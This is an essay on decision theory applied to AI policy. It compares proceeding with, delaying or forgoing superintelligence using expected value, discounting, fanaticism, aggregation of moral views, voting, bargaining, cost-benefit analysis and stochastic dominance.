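A higher discount rate makes the sums in the model finite. With AI growth of 20 per cent and θ = 0.7, the rate has to be above 6 per cent. Even at 6 per cent, the well-being of people 100 years from now counts for about a four-hundredth as much as that of people today, and anyone who thinks a life matters equally whenever it is lived will object. Discounting also doesn't remove the infinite expected value of a St Petersburg game that somebody might play tomorrow.

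Another fix is to count welfare only up to a fixed date. At a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, θ = 0.7 and AI growth of 30 per cent, the comparison is undefined over an unlimited future. With the same values, the formula gives a tolerable risk of 63 per cent if the planner counts only 20 years, 94 per cent over 50 years and 99.8 per cent over 100 years. The answer therefore depends on the date chosen, and as that date moves later, the undefined cell in the table becomes a "TAI" cell. A century of growth at this rate would also multiply consumption by about ten trillion, which physical limits would probably prevent. The infinities in the table come from assuming that growth never slows. If consumption levelled off at any height, any positive discount rate would make welfare finite.

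### Comparing policies by their differences

The philosopher Mark Colyvan suggests leaving the two totals alone and adding up the differences between them. For policies A and B, his relative expectation is

p(S1) × [v(A in S1) − v(B in S1)] + p(S2) × [v(A in S2) − v(B in S2)] + …

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares options A and B by subtracting B's payoff from A's in each possible state, weighting each difference by the state's probability, and adding up the weighted differences. If the total is above zero, A is better. In Colyvan's Petrograd game, every prize is one unit larger than in the St Petersburg game. Both games have infinite expected value, but Petrograd has a relative expectation of 1 over St Petersburg.

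The method works the same way for AI policies. Suppose the world contains a source of value that no AI policy affects, and its size follows the St Petersburg game. Proceed, Delay and Forgo then all have infinite expected value. The extra value is the same for every policy in any given future, so it cancels, and Delay is still 7.5 points better than Proceed. The comparison requires a table that shows the value of every policy in the same set of futures, not a separate list of probabilities for each policy.

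Sempere's *Infinite Ethics 101* gives a less clear-cut case. Prospect A pays 100 with probability 1/2, then 2, 4, 8 and so on with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Prospect B pays 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on with the same probabilities, starting at 1/2. Sempere prefers B, and B is also better by relative expectation if the same coin decides both. B loses 49 in expectation on the first outcome and gains 1/2 on each later one. The next 98 outcomes only make up the loss, so B moves ahead only because of outcomes with a probability below about one in 10^30. Someone who thinks such remote possibilities shouldn't decide anything will prefer A.

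Relative expectation gives no answer when the differences are infinite. Suppose flourishing, early or late, has the value of a St Petersburg game. Delay is then infinitely better than Proceed in S2 and infinitely worse in S4, and these differences can't be added. Yet Delay seems clearly better, since it has the higher chance of flourishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more complex theory by Paul Bartha that measures one option against a gamble between two others, so it can use the chances of flourishing directly. But his theory sometimes gives two gambles the same score even though one is strictly better.

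Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the problem might affect every choice. He assumes that a life counts equally whenever it is lived, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in individual lives, and that the best option has the highest expected sum. On these assumptions, the future as a whole has no expected value if there is any chance above zero that someone will one day play a Pasadena game with moral stakes. Wilkinson admits that we may know nobody will ever play such a game. He puts more weight on a model of what happens after our evidence runs out, in which life exists in separate clusters that reproduce. He calls the model "very speculative", but argues that under it the total value of the future can have a probability distribution with no average.

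The Cauchy distribution shows how this can happen. It looks like an ordinary bell curve centred on zero but has much thicker tails. If an analyst ignores values beyond a million in either direction, the average is zero. If the upper limit is ten million and the lower limit is minus one million, the average is about 0.73, and multiplying both limits by the same amount barely changes it. The average therefore depends on how the analyst cuts off the best and worst outcomes, although both are extremely unlikely. Wilkinson finds that several existing extensions of expected value theory can't handle the distributions he considers, and proposes a stronger one. His argument doesn't apply to anyone who puts upper and lower limits on the value of the future.

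### When one enormous value decides everything

Finite numbers can cause similar problems if one of them is large enough. An online forum post arguing for an AI pause assumes that superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance if developers delay it until 2100. It values a good outcome at 10^26 dollars, a trillion times the world's current annual output, a bad outcome at −10^18 dollars, and a world without superintelligence at zero. Waiting costs 1 per cent of the value of a good outcome. The expected value is then higher for 2100, at about 6.9 × 10^25 dollars, than for 2034, at about 5 × 10^25.

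Only the value of a good outcome and each policy's chance of reaching it matter here. The possible catastrophe in 2034 subtracts 5 × 10^17 dollars, or about a hundred-millionth of the total, and making it a thousand times worse would still barely change the total. Waiting beats launching in 2034 as long as it raises the chance of success from 50 per cent to at least 50.5 per cent, so the argument holds for anyone who thinks 66 years of safety research would help even slightly. One reader objected that a world run by AI systems with strange goals might have some value. This would change the ranking only if such a world were worth more than about 96 per cent as much as a good one.

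On the same numbers, launching is better than Forgo, a permanent ban on superintelligence, if the chance of success is above one in 100 million. So a calculation meant to support caution would also support a launch that was almost certain to kill everyone, if Forgo was the only alternative. On valuation A, launching would be better than Forgo only if the chance of success was above 40 per cent.

A second enormous value can reverse the result again. Some people fear futures full of suffering that would be much worse than extinction. If such a future is 10,000 times as bad as the good one is good, a chance of about 7 in 100,000 that it follows a delayed launch is enough to make the ban better. These two numbers would determine which policy is better, but nobody can estimate either accurately.

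Vast values also make very small changes in probability seem important. If a good future is worth 10^26 dollars, raising its chance by one in a trillion is worth 10^14 dollars, about as much as the world produces in a year. Someone who followed the calculation strictly should be willing to give up nearly all of a year's output for that increase.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of rejecting such bargains has a serious drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth taking.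 After 50,000 swaps, the person has traded a certain year of life for a ticket that offers 10^50,000 years but works with a probability below one in 10^21, so they will almost certainly die that night.

There are three ways to respond. Someone can take every swap and accept the final gamble, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. They can refuse a swap at some point, however many extra years it offers for a slight increase in risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. Or they can say that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If large enough gains always justify a slight loss of probability, a chain of such trades leads from certainty to a chance of success as close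 to zero as you like.

Someone who maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Without a limit, for any certain good x and any probability p, however small, some prize y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so a chance p of y beats x. If value is limited, no prize can do this once p is small enough. Bostrom's undiscounted count of life-years is therefore reckless. If success brought 5 billion years of life and the alternative was 40 more years, people with his mild risk aversion could launch with about a one-in-a-million chance of survival. Discounting later years limits the value of any lifespan and makes the same model timid.

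Francis's *Summary* gives an everyday example of each fault. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow 20,000 pounds from a violent loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

Timidity is easiest to accept for money. Growiec and Prettner's planner is timid about consumption when θ is above 1, because utility then has a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of additional good lives has a ceiling, and they doubt even more that the badness of suffering has a limit, since another year of misery seems as bad as the last.

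They also argue that a limit on total value makes present choices depend on remote events. Suppose N billion good lives are worth 100N/(N + 10), which approaches a ceiling of 100. One policy creates 10 billion lives for certain, and another has an even chance of creating 40 billion or none. The certain policy scores higher, 50 to 40. But if 100 billion good lives have already taken place in a distant galaxy, the gamble scores higher, about 92.1 to 91.7, even though neither policy affects those lives. An analyst could avoid this by applying the formula only to the lives a policy adds, but would then have to explain why a life counts for less when the same policy creates many others, but not when those others already exist.

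Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness conflicts with plausible principles of dominance. The problem resembles the St Petersburg game, which is worth more in expectation than any prize it can pay. A reckless planner would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward that is certain. Such a planner would ignore ordinary evidence about which policy saves more lives unless that evidence also bore on the chance of an infinite reward.

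A different reply is to ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon put the threshold at one in 10,000 because that is about a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which such a man ignores. That people do ignore such risks doesn't show that they should. A fixed threshold also makes the result depend on how finely an analyst divides the futures. An analyst who split a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe into 200 separate causes, each with a chance of one in 20,000, would ignore the whole risk. The philosopher Nicholas Smith therefore lets the threshold vary from one decision to another. But he argues only that people may ignore probabilities below it, so his view still permits someone to count them and pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game.

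Some philosophers accept the reckless conclusion, which is often called fanaticism. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines two recent arguments for it, including Beckstead and Thomas's argument about remote events. Other philosophers use expected values where they exist and look for a weaker rule for the remaining cases. Sempere uses dominance as this backup rule, and criticises Christian Tarsney's proposal to replace expected value with dominance altogether.

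A planner who can't decide between these views might give each a probability and average over them. Beckstead and Thomas warn that this doesn't produce a compromise. Even if the planner is 99 per cent sure that value has a ceiling, the other 1 per cent multiplies a value with no ceiling, so a large enough prize outweighs everything that matters on the first view. The planner then acts recklessly while believing that recklessness is probably a mistake. To avoid this, the planner has to combine the views in some other way, for example by limiting each view's influence on the decision.

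## When people disagree about how good the outcomes are

Any of the three policies in the illustrative table can come first, depending on how much better people consider one outcome than another. Valuations B and C below use the same probabilities and order of outcomes as valuation A, and change only the values of the continued world and late flourishing. These values are also illustrative.

| Valuation | Catastrophe | Continued world | Late flourishing | Early flourishing | EV of Proceed | EV of Delay | EV of Forgo |
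|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | 90 | 100 | 60 | 67.5 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 80 | 95 | 100 | 60 | 71.25 | 80 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 37.5 | 20 |

Delay wins on A, Forgo on B and Proceed on C.

Valuation B suits someone who thinks life is already good and would accept at most a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe to get from the continued world to early flourishing. Jones's planner with θ at 2 is more cautious and puts the continued world at 95. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, mentions straw polls in which people generally refused a 50/50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Anyone who refuses that gamble values their present life at more than 50 on this scale, although the paper notes that a plain desire not to die could explain the refusals.

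Valuation C suits someone who would lose a lot by waiting. It rates late flourishing at 50, no better than a coin flip between early flourishing and catastrophe. On Bostrom's count of life-years, late flourishing falls to 50 after a delay of about 29 years for the average person, but after only about seven years for someone who can expect ten more years of life. People with elderly parents may also favor this valuation for their parents' sake.

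In *Winning the power to lose*, KatjaGrace (2025) argues that AI risk puts most people on the same side, since everyone gains from a great future and from staying alive. Adam Kaufman replied that some people would accept a 50 per cent chance of death for a 50 per cent chance of safe superintelligence, while others wouldn't risk a 10 per cent chance of extinction for a 90 per cent chance of utopia. The first group values the continued world at 50 or less, so on the illustrative probabilities they always prefer Proceed to Forgo. The second group values it above 90 and always chooses Forgo, because neither other policy can score above 75.

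### Living people or everyone who might live

Valuations differ most depending on whether they count people who may never be born. In an article on what he calls astronomical waste, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10^13 stars could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them means losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

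Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of failure matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Suppose a settled supercluster would produce value at a steady rate for T years. Arriving d years late loses a fraction d/T of the total, while never arriving loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if T is only one billion, cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

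On this impersonal view, flourishing that arrives five years late is still worth 99.9999995 points in the illustrative table, and Delay scores higher than Proceed until the wait reaches 200 million years. On the person-affecting count of life-years, the two policies tie when the delay is about 9.3 years. With these numbers, Delay is therefore better on both views if the wait is five years, but only on the impersonal view if it is twenty.

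Ten million years would be a poor guide to how long people should wait, because it leaves out the background extinction risk in Binder's model. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year and superintelligence would end it, cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point justifies only about ten years of waiting. On the impersonal view, whether Forgo is better than Delay depends on how likely people are to settle other stars without superintelligence. If they never could, a permanent ban would lose nearly all the value of the future. Forgo is better only if the chance is above about 75 per cent.

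The 2003 article also considers a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see space settled, each person would lose about 40 years of life in an extinction. Bostrom regards that as a large disaster, but on a similar scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it is not automatically the first priority. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that some people alive today will live to see it, the benefit to them could be astronomical. They then have reason to want speed as well as safety, and must weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bostrom's 2026 timing model quantifies that trade-off.

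Haggstrom has objected to using either kind of calculation to guide policy. He quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom values cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives or more, which implies a future of at least 10^16 people. In a 2016 book, Haggstrom wrote that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took that reasoning literally. He now has the same worry, more strongly, about the 2026 person-affecting paper.

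### How much risk to accept for a year

People can compare valuations without arguing about points by asking how much extra existential risk each would accept to avoid a year's delay. Several people gave figures in the discussion of KatjaGrace's post. The last row follows from Bostrom's figure of ten million years of delay per percentage point of risk.

| View | Extra risk worth accepting to avoid a year's delay |
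|---|---|
| Logan Riggs, counting living people equally | about 1% |
| Matthew Barnett, on common-sense morality | closer to 1% than 0.1% |
| Ryan Greenblatt, all things considered | 0.1% |
| habryka, on what society would endorse | 0.01% |
| Ryan Greenblatt, if deaths are the only cost of delay | 0.002% |
| Bostrom in 2003 | 0.0000001% |

Riggs notes that about 1 per cent of people die each year. If superintelligence would save them, delaying it by a year would let 1 per cent of the population die, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least that much. He adds that someone who cares mostly about their young children would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.1 per cent or even 0.02 per cent, because children are much less likely to die in any given year.

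Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives two very different figures because he thinks delay does harm beyond the deaths it allows. A nuclear war or pandemic during the wait could leave worse people in charge of AI, and he puts the chance of such a shock at about 1 per cent a year. His higher figure therefore comes mainly from concern about the long-term future. He and Barnett, who describes himself as on the accelerationist side, also disagree about what ordinary people value. Barnett points to heavy spending on healthcare, high government debt and falling birth rates as signs that people care mostly about those already alive. Greenblatt answers that people also spend little on preventing ageing, and that most mind a child's death far more than a death in old age.

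Part of the dispute is about facts. Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4 per cent, and doubts that a one-year pause would reduce it much, because he thinks safety research depends on developing and using the technology. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed two-year pause might halve the risk of an AI takeover. A two-year pause that halved a 4 per cent risk would remove one percentage point a year, which would roughly meet even Riggs's standard. If halving the risk took five years, the reduction would be 0.4 points a year, which is too little for Riggs but four times what Greenblatt requires. A pause that achieves nothing fails every test in the table, so differences in values change the verdict only when a delay reduces the risk by a moderate amount.

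### Disagreement about the order

Catastrophe comes last in valuations A, B and C, but some people dispute that too. Barnett thinks satisfying preferences is what matters, and that advanced AI systems able to make long-term plans would probably have preferences that count. AI systems that replaced people might build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nothing of value. He would still regard the death of everyone now alive as a tragedy, but he does not favour humans over AI systems in the distant future.

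Suppose every catastrophe in the illustrative table leads to a world of AI successors worth w points. On valuation A, Proceed then scores 60 + 0.4w and Delay scores 67.5 + 0.25w, so Proceed scores higher only if w is above 50. The continued human world is worth 40, so favoring Proceed requires thinking that a world without people would be better than that, not just that AI successors might have some value.

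Greenblatt accepts that, on a preference-based view, a world run by an AI that wants only paperclips could have some good in it. But he argues that on any plausible version of that view, some worlds are better than others by many orders of magnitude, so people should care a great deal about which one they get. That seems right, and since nobody knows what goals AI successors would have, their world could be much better or much worse than ours. Someone who values the survival of humanity for its own sake can also reject Barnett's starting point without making a factual mistake.

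Other people think some futures would be worse than extinction. Suppose one catastrophe in ten leads to permanent mass suffering, worth −1,000, and the rest are extinctions, worth 0. The average catastrophe is then worth −100, which lowers Proceed to 20 and Delay to 42.5 on valuation A, while Forgo stays at 40. If the suffering is worth −1,200 instead, Delay falls to 37.5 and Forgo has the highest value. But a world without superintelligence could also end in a cruel and permanent dictatorship, so adding suffering only to Proceed and Delay biases the comparison.

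*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a common intuition that a happy society of a hundred billion people is already close to the best possible future, so making it ten times larger would add little. Like Beckstead and Thomas, the paper doubts that suffering has a similar limit. If goodness has a limit and badness does not, the worst use of the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in 10^22 chance of that worst case would then make humanity's survival worse in expectation than extinction. The paper treats this result as a reason to doubt such valuations, not to seek extinction.

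### Futures between catastrophe and success

The illustrative table gives all early flourishing the same value. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that real futures differ too much in value for this, and rejects Bostrom's Maxipok rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would permanently make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government.

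The paper splits a policy's advantage over a baseline into two parts:

EV(x) − EV(b) = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

Here x is the policy, b is the baseline, P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the average value of the future if people avoid it. The first part, the existential impact, is the gain from changing the risk of catastrophe. The second, the trajectory impact, is the gain or loss from changing how good the surviving futures are. For the world government, they are 1 and −5. With Proceed as the baseline, the illustrative valuations give these results:

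| Valuation | Delay: existential impact | Delay: trajectory impact | Forgo: existential impact | Forgo: trajectory impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | −7.5 | 40 | −60 |
| B | 15 | −3.75 | 40 | −20 |
| C | 15 | −37.5 | 40 | −80 |

Existential impact is the same under all three valuations, which differ only in trajectory impact. Forgo is therefore the maxipok choice under all three, unless the continued world itself counts as a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

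Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either excellent or close to worthless. One argument for this is that any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is good and pursue it. The paper replies that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. A second argument is that value has a low upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would reach. But a civilisation that also produced a lot of suffering could end up anywhere below that limit. A third is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make every lesser future nearly worthless by comparison. But different groups might control different parts of space, and the future's value would then depend on how much of space went to the groups with the best aims.

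These differences matter only if they last. Wars and dictatorships have always ended eventually, but the paper argues that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely because they can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against the original. The paper rates such a lock-in as at least as likely as extinction this century. This estimate is only a judgement, but a lock-in would matter even if its probability were modest.

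Delay might therefore make late flourishing better or worse. The paper lists slower AI development among the ways to give people time to reflect before a lock-in. If that time raised the value of late flourishing to 110, above that of early flourishing, Delay would score 82.5 on the illustrative probabilities. But enforcing a delay might require an intrusive global authority. If that made late flourishing 5 per cent worse than on valuation A, Delay would score about 64, still higher than Proceed. Proceed would score higher if the loss were more than about 11 per cent.

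### Requiring every valuation to agree

A cautious response to disagreement is to prefer one policy to another only when it is better on every reasonable valuation. The economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok gave this rule a mathematical basis in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004). They drop the standard assumption that people can rank any two gambles but keep the others, such as the requirement that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change their order. They prove that preferences meeting these remaining assumptions match a set of utility functions instead of a single one. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. If each gamble has the higher expected utility on some function, the two are unranked.

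The unanimity rule doesn't require a common scale, because it never adds one valuation to another. But on A, B and C, it doesn't rank any of the three policies above another. It does rank Delay above a worse-run version of Delay with a 0.74 chance of success, which is useful but doesn't resolve any disagreement.

The rule is more helpful when better options are available. The plan to proceed if a flawless test says it is safe, and otherwise delay, scores 82.5 on A, 83.75 on B and 72.5 on C, so it beats all three original policies on every valuation. But someone who valued the continued world at 90 would still prefer Forgo, so the result depends on which valuations count as reasonable, and including a single extreme one can prevent any agreement.

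Incomplete rankings can also permit a series of switches that leaves a government worse off on every valuation. Unanimity does not rank Delay against Proceed, so the government may switch from Delay to Proceed. Unanimity does not rank Proceed against the worse-run Delay either, so the government may then switch to that. To avoid this loss, it has to remember the options it has given up and refuse anything that is worse than one of them on every valuation.

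### Weighting the valuations

A planner who is unsure which valuation is right could instead give each one a credence, meaning a probability that it is correct, and take the weighted average. *Accounting for Context* (2026) calls this the standard way to combine moral views under uncertainty. With equal credence in A, B and C, Proceed averages 60, Delay 58.75 and Forgo 46.7. Proceed comes out slightly ahead of Delay even though Delay scores higher on A and B, because Delay leads by only 7.5 points on A and 11.25 on B but trails by 22.5 on C.

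But the size of a point is arbitrary, and nothing in A or C shows that a point on one is worth the same as a point on the other. If A's stakes are ten times as large, Delay averages 261.25 and Proceed 240. Delay wins once A's stakes are more than 1.5 times those of the others. If B's stakes are six times as large instead, Forgo wins.

*Beyond Existential Risk* lists five ways to put valuations on a common scale and reports no consensus on which is right, or on whether such comparisons are meaningful. Some methods pick two outcomes and assume the distance between them is the same in every valuation. Each row in the table below sets the distance between a different pair of outcomes to 100 points, then averages A, B and C with equal weight.

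| Distance set at 100 points | Proceed | Delay | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe to early flourishing | 60 | 58.75 | 46.7 |
| Catastrophe to continued world | 175 | 148.4 | 100 |
| Continued world to early flourishing | 158.3 | 171.9 | 163.9 |
| Late to early flourishing | 640 | 725 | 680 |

Proceed wins in the first two rows and Delay in the last two. The first row corresponds to a method that treats the distance between the best and worst possible outcomes as equal on every view. This assumes that someone who sees little at stake in the future should have as much influence as someone who sees a great deal at stake, so the method is less neutral than it sounds.

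When a method lets the stakes differ between views, the view with the most at stake can determine the decision. This happens when a planner averages views with and without a ceiling on value. A view on which the best use of resources is 100,000 times better than ordinary uses outweighs one on which it is 1,000 times better, unless the first view is at least 100 times less likely. A still more extreme view can outweigh both, and so on without end.

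Averaging can also break the seemingly undeniable rule that if every view prefers one option, the combined ranking should too. This can't happen with fixed weights, but *Accounting for Context* adjusts the weights to the situation and finds that the average can then go against a unanimous preference. It argues that this is acceptable despite looking paradoxical, though most people would probably want a strong reason before choosing a policy that every view they take seriously ranks below another.

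### Voting and bargaining

Voting avoids the problem of scale because it uses only each valuation's ranking. A ranks Delay first, then Proceed, then Forgo. B ranks Forgo first, then Delay, then Proceed. C ranks Proceed first, then Delay, then Forgo. Each policy gets one first place, but Delay beats each of the others by two votes to one. Majority voting therefore chooses Delay, whereas the equal average chose Proceed. However, voting ignores how much worse Delay is than Proceed under C. The result also depends on how finely people divide up the views. Splitting C into three slight variants, each with its own vote, would give Proceed a majority, so each vote's weight should match the credence in that valuation.

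Bargaining can take into account how strongly each side feels without measuring both sides on a common scale, since each side only has to compare a deal with what it would get if talks failed. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems make moral decisions in a similar way. The system would follow simple rules in ordinary cases, but in unusual cases with moderate or high stakes it would simulate what rational bargainers with perfect information and unlimited time would agree to.

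For AI policy, the outcome depends heavily on the fallback, which is what happens if talks fail. If companies would then build superintelligence as fast as they can, the fallback is Proceed. Supporters of C would reject Delay, and supporters of A and C would reject Forgo, so Proceed would stand. If nobody may build superintelligence without an agreement, the fallback is Forgo, and supporters of B would veto both other policies. All three groups would accept the plan with a flawless test under either fallback. A less demanding compromise would be to reduce what supporters of C lose by waiting. Greenblatt's proposed pause would halt advances in general capability but let people keep applying existing systems. If those applications improved medicine enough to raise late flourishing from 50 to more than 80 on valuation C, Delay would rank above Proceed on all three valuations.

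People can also disagree about which of these procedures to use. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that people disagree about how to resolve disagreements over values as well as about the values themselves. It argues that this uncertainty removes any simple justification for imposing one set of values on everyone through AI. A government that averaged A, B and C in private would have similar difficulty justifying its choice to the people who lost.

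### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Some policies are worth adopting on almost any of these valuations. Shulman and Thornley argue for preventing catastrophes using the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They estimate that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together carry about a 1.85 per cent risk per decade of killing at least 5 billion people. That gives the average American roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

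They propose measures including better protective equipment, early detection of new diseases, nuclear arms control and AI safety research, at a cost of under 400 billion dollars over a decade. If these cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At 7 million dollars a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth 1.27 trillion dollars. Discounting it by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves 646 billion. About 517 billion of this goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if future generations count for nothing. If the measures instead cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and we use the Department's main figure of 11.8 million dollars a life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

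The least certain number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as a minimum. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit present evidence, and think the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious assumptions, the spending breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points, or 0.08 when counting only living Americans. Someone who thinks governments would waste most of the money could reasonably doubt that it would achieve even that reduction.

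Shulman and Thornley prefer a cost-benefit argument to one based on the vast number of people who might live in the future, because the latter could justify almost any sacrifice. A government that followed the second argument might pay researchers to stop working on slightly risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would reject such a government. Shulman and Thornley think spending guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

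Their calculation does not cover Delay or Forgo. AI safety and governance account for at most 10 billion dollars of the proposed spending, and a pause would have downsides that the calculation leaves out. They list very cautious regulation of technology among the burdens of the more extreme approach, because people alive today might miss cures for diseases. Someone who holds valuation C could support all the spending and still oppose a delay.

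## Stochastic dominance: comparing policies by the ranking of outcomes

The outcomes have the same order under valuations A, B and C, though the distances between them differ. From worst to best, they are catastrophe, the continued world, late flourishing and early flourishing. Sometimes the order alone is enough to choose between two policies, as with Delay and the worse-run version that has a 0.74 chance of success.

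First-order stochastic dominance extends this reasoning to any two policies. One policy dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to produce that outcome or a better one, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. The table gives these probabilities for the illustrative policies.

| Chance of reaching at least | Proceed | Delay | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| the continued world | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |
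| late flourishing | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| early flourishing | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Delay is ahead of Proceed in the first two rows, but only Proceed can bring early flourishing, so neither dominates the other. Forgo is ahead of both in the first row and behind both in the second, so none of these three policies dominates another.

If early and late flourishing count as exactly equally good, the last row drops out and Delay dominates Proceed. On the impersonal view, a five-year wait lowers the value by less than a millionth of a point, but even that prevents dominance, because dominance depends only on how outcomes rank, not on how much better one is than another.

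### Why a dominating policy wins on every valuation

Expected value can be built up in steps. Every policy leads at least to the value of catastrophe, and each step up to a better outcome adds the size of the step times the chance of getting that far:

EV = v(catastrophe)
+ P(continued world or better) × [v(continued world) − v(catastrophe)]
+ P(late flourishing or better) × [v(late flourishing) − v(continued world)]
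+ P(early flourishing) × [v(early flourishing) − v(late flourishing)]

For Delay on valuation A, this gives 0 + 0.75 × 40 + 0.75 × 50 + 0 × 10 = 67.5, as before. Every bracket is positive on any valuation that respects the order. A dominating policy's probability is at least as high in every line and higher in at least one, so its total must be higher.

Conversely, if a policy is behind at even one step, some valuation makes that step large enough to put the policy behind overall. Delay is behind Proceed only at the last step, but that makes it lose whenever late flourishing is worth less than 80 points, as in valuation C. First-order dominance therefore means that all valuations that rank the outcomes in the same order agree on which policy is better.

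A dominating policy can still do worse in some futures. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) gives the example of two tickets for one coin flip. One pays a dollar on heads and the other pays two dollars on tails. The second ticket dominates, although it does worse if the coin lands heads. Similarly, when early and late flourishing count as equal, Delay dominates Proceed even though Delay ends in catastrophe in S4, where Proceed succeeds.

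The reason to accept the rule against choosing dominated options is that only the chances of the outcomes should matter. We can divide the four futures into 20 slices, each with a probability of 0.05. Proceed leads to flourishing in 12 slices and Delay in 15. If it doesn't matter which slice brings which outcome, we can rearrange Delay's results so that it leads to flourishing in every slice where Proceed does, plus three more. Tarsney considers this rule almost uncontroversial, and even most alternatives to expected value theory satisfy it.

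### Leaving out people who like risk

First-order dominance is hard to achieve partly because even risk-seeking people must consider the policy at least as good as the alternative. Second-order dominance drops this requirement. One policy second-order dominates another if everyone who prefers more to less and is risk-averse on a given scale considers it at least as good, and some of them consider it better.

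To test for second-order stochastic dominance, a planner picks a level on the scale and calculates each policy's average shortfall from that level, counting any outcome above it as zero shortfall. One policy dominates another if its average shortfall is never larger at any level and is smaller at some level. On valuation A's scale, the planner only needs to check the levels equal to the outcomes' values.

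| Average shortfall below | Proceed | Delay | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| 90 points | 36 | 22.5 | 50 |
| 100 points | 40 | 32.5 | 60 |

Delay's average shortfall is smaller than Proceed's at every level, so every risk-averse chooser should prefer it. This also follows directly from risk aversion, because each extra point matters no more to a risk-averse person than the one before. The first 90 points therefore bring at least nine-tenths of the benefit of 100. Delay provides at least 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 of that benefit on average, compared with 0.60 for Proceed.

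Stochastic dominance still doesn't rank Forgo against Delay or Proceed. If the benefit of x points is the square root of x (a power of 0.5), Delay scores 7.1, Forgo 6.3 and Proceed 6.0. Lower powers are more risk-averse, and Forgo scores higher than Delay when the power is below about 0.35.

This argument depends on how the outcomes are scored as well as how they are ranked. On valuation C's scale, for example, a risk-neutral person prefers Proceed. The points must also measure something like years of life rather than willingness to gamble. If valuation A comes from asking people which risks they would accept, the numbers already include their risk aversion, and adjusting the scale for it would count it twice.

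### When some outcomes have no ranking

Some people may think a good world without superintelligence is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as one transformed by it. Dominance can still be applied to such an incomplete ranking if the planner compares sets of outcomes. If a set includes an outcome, it must also include every better outcome. One policy dominates another if, for every such set, it is at least as likely to lead to an outcome in that set, and for at least one set it is more likely.

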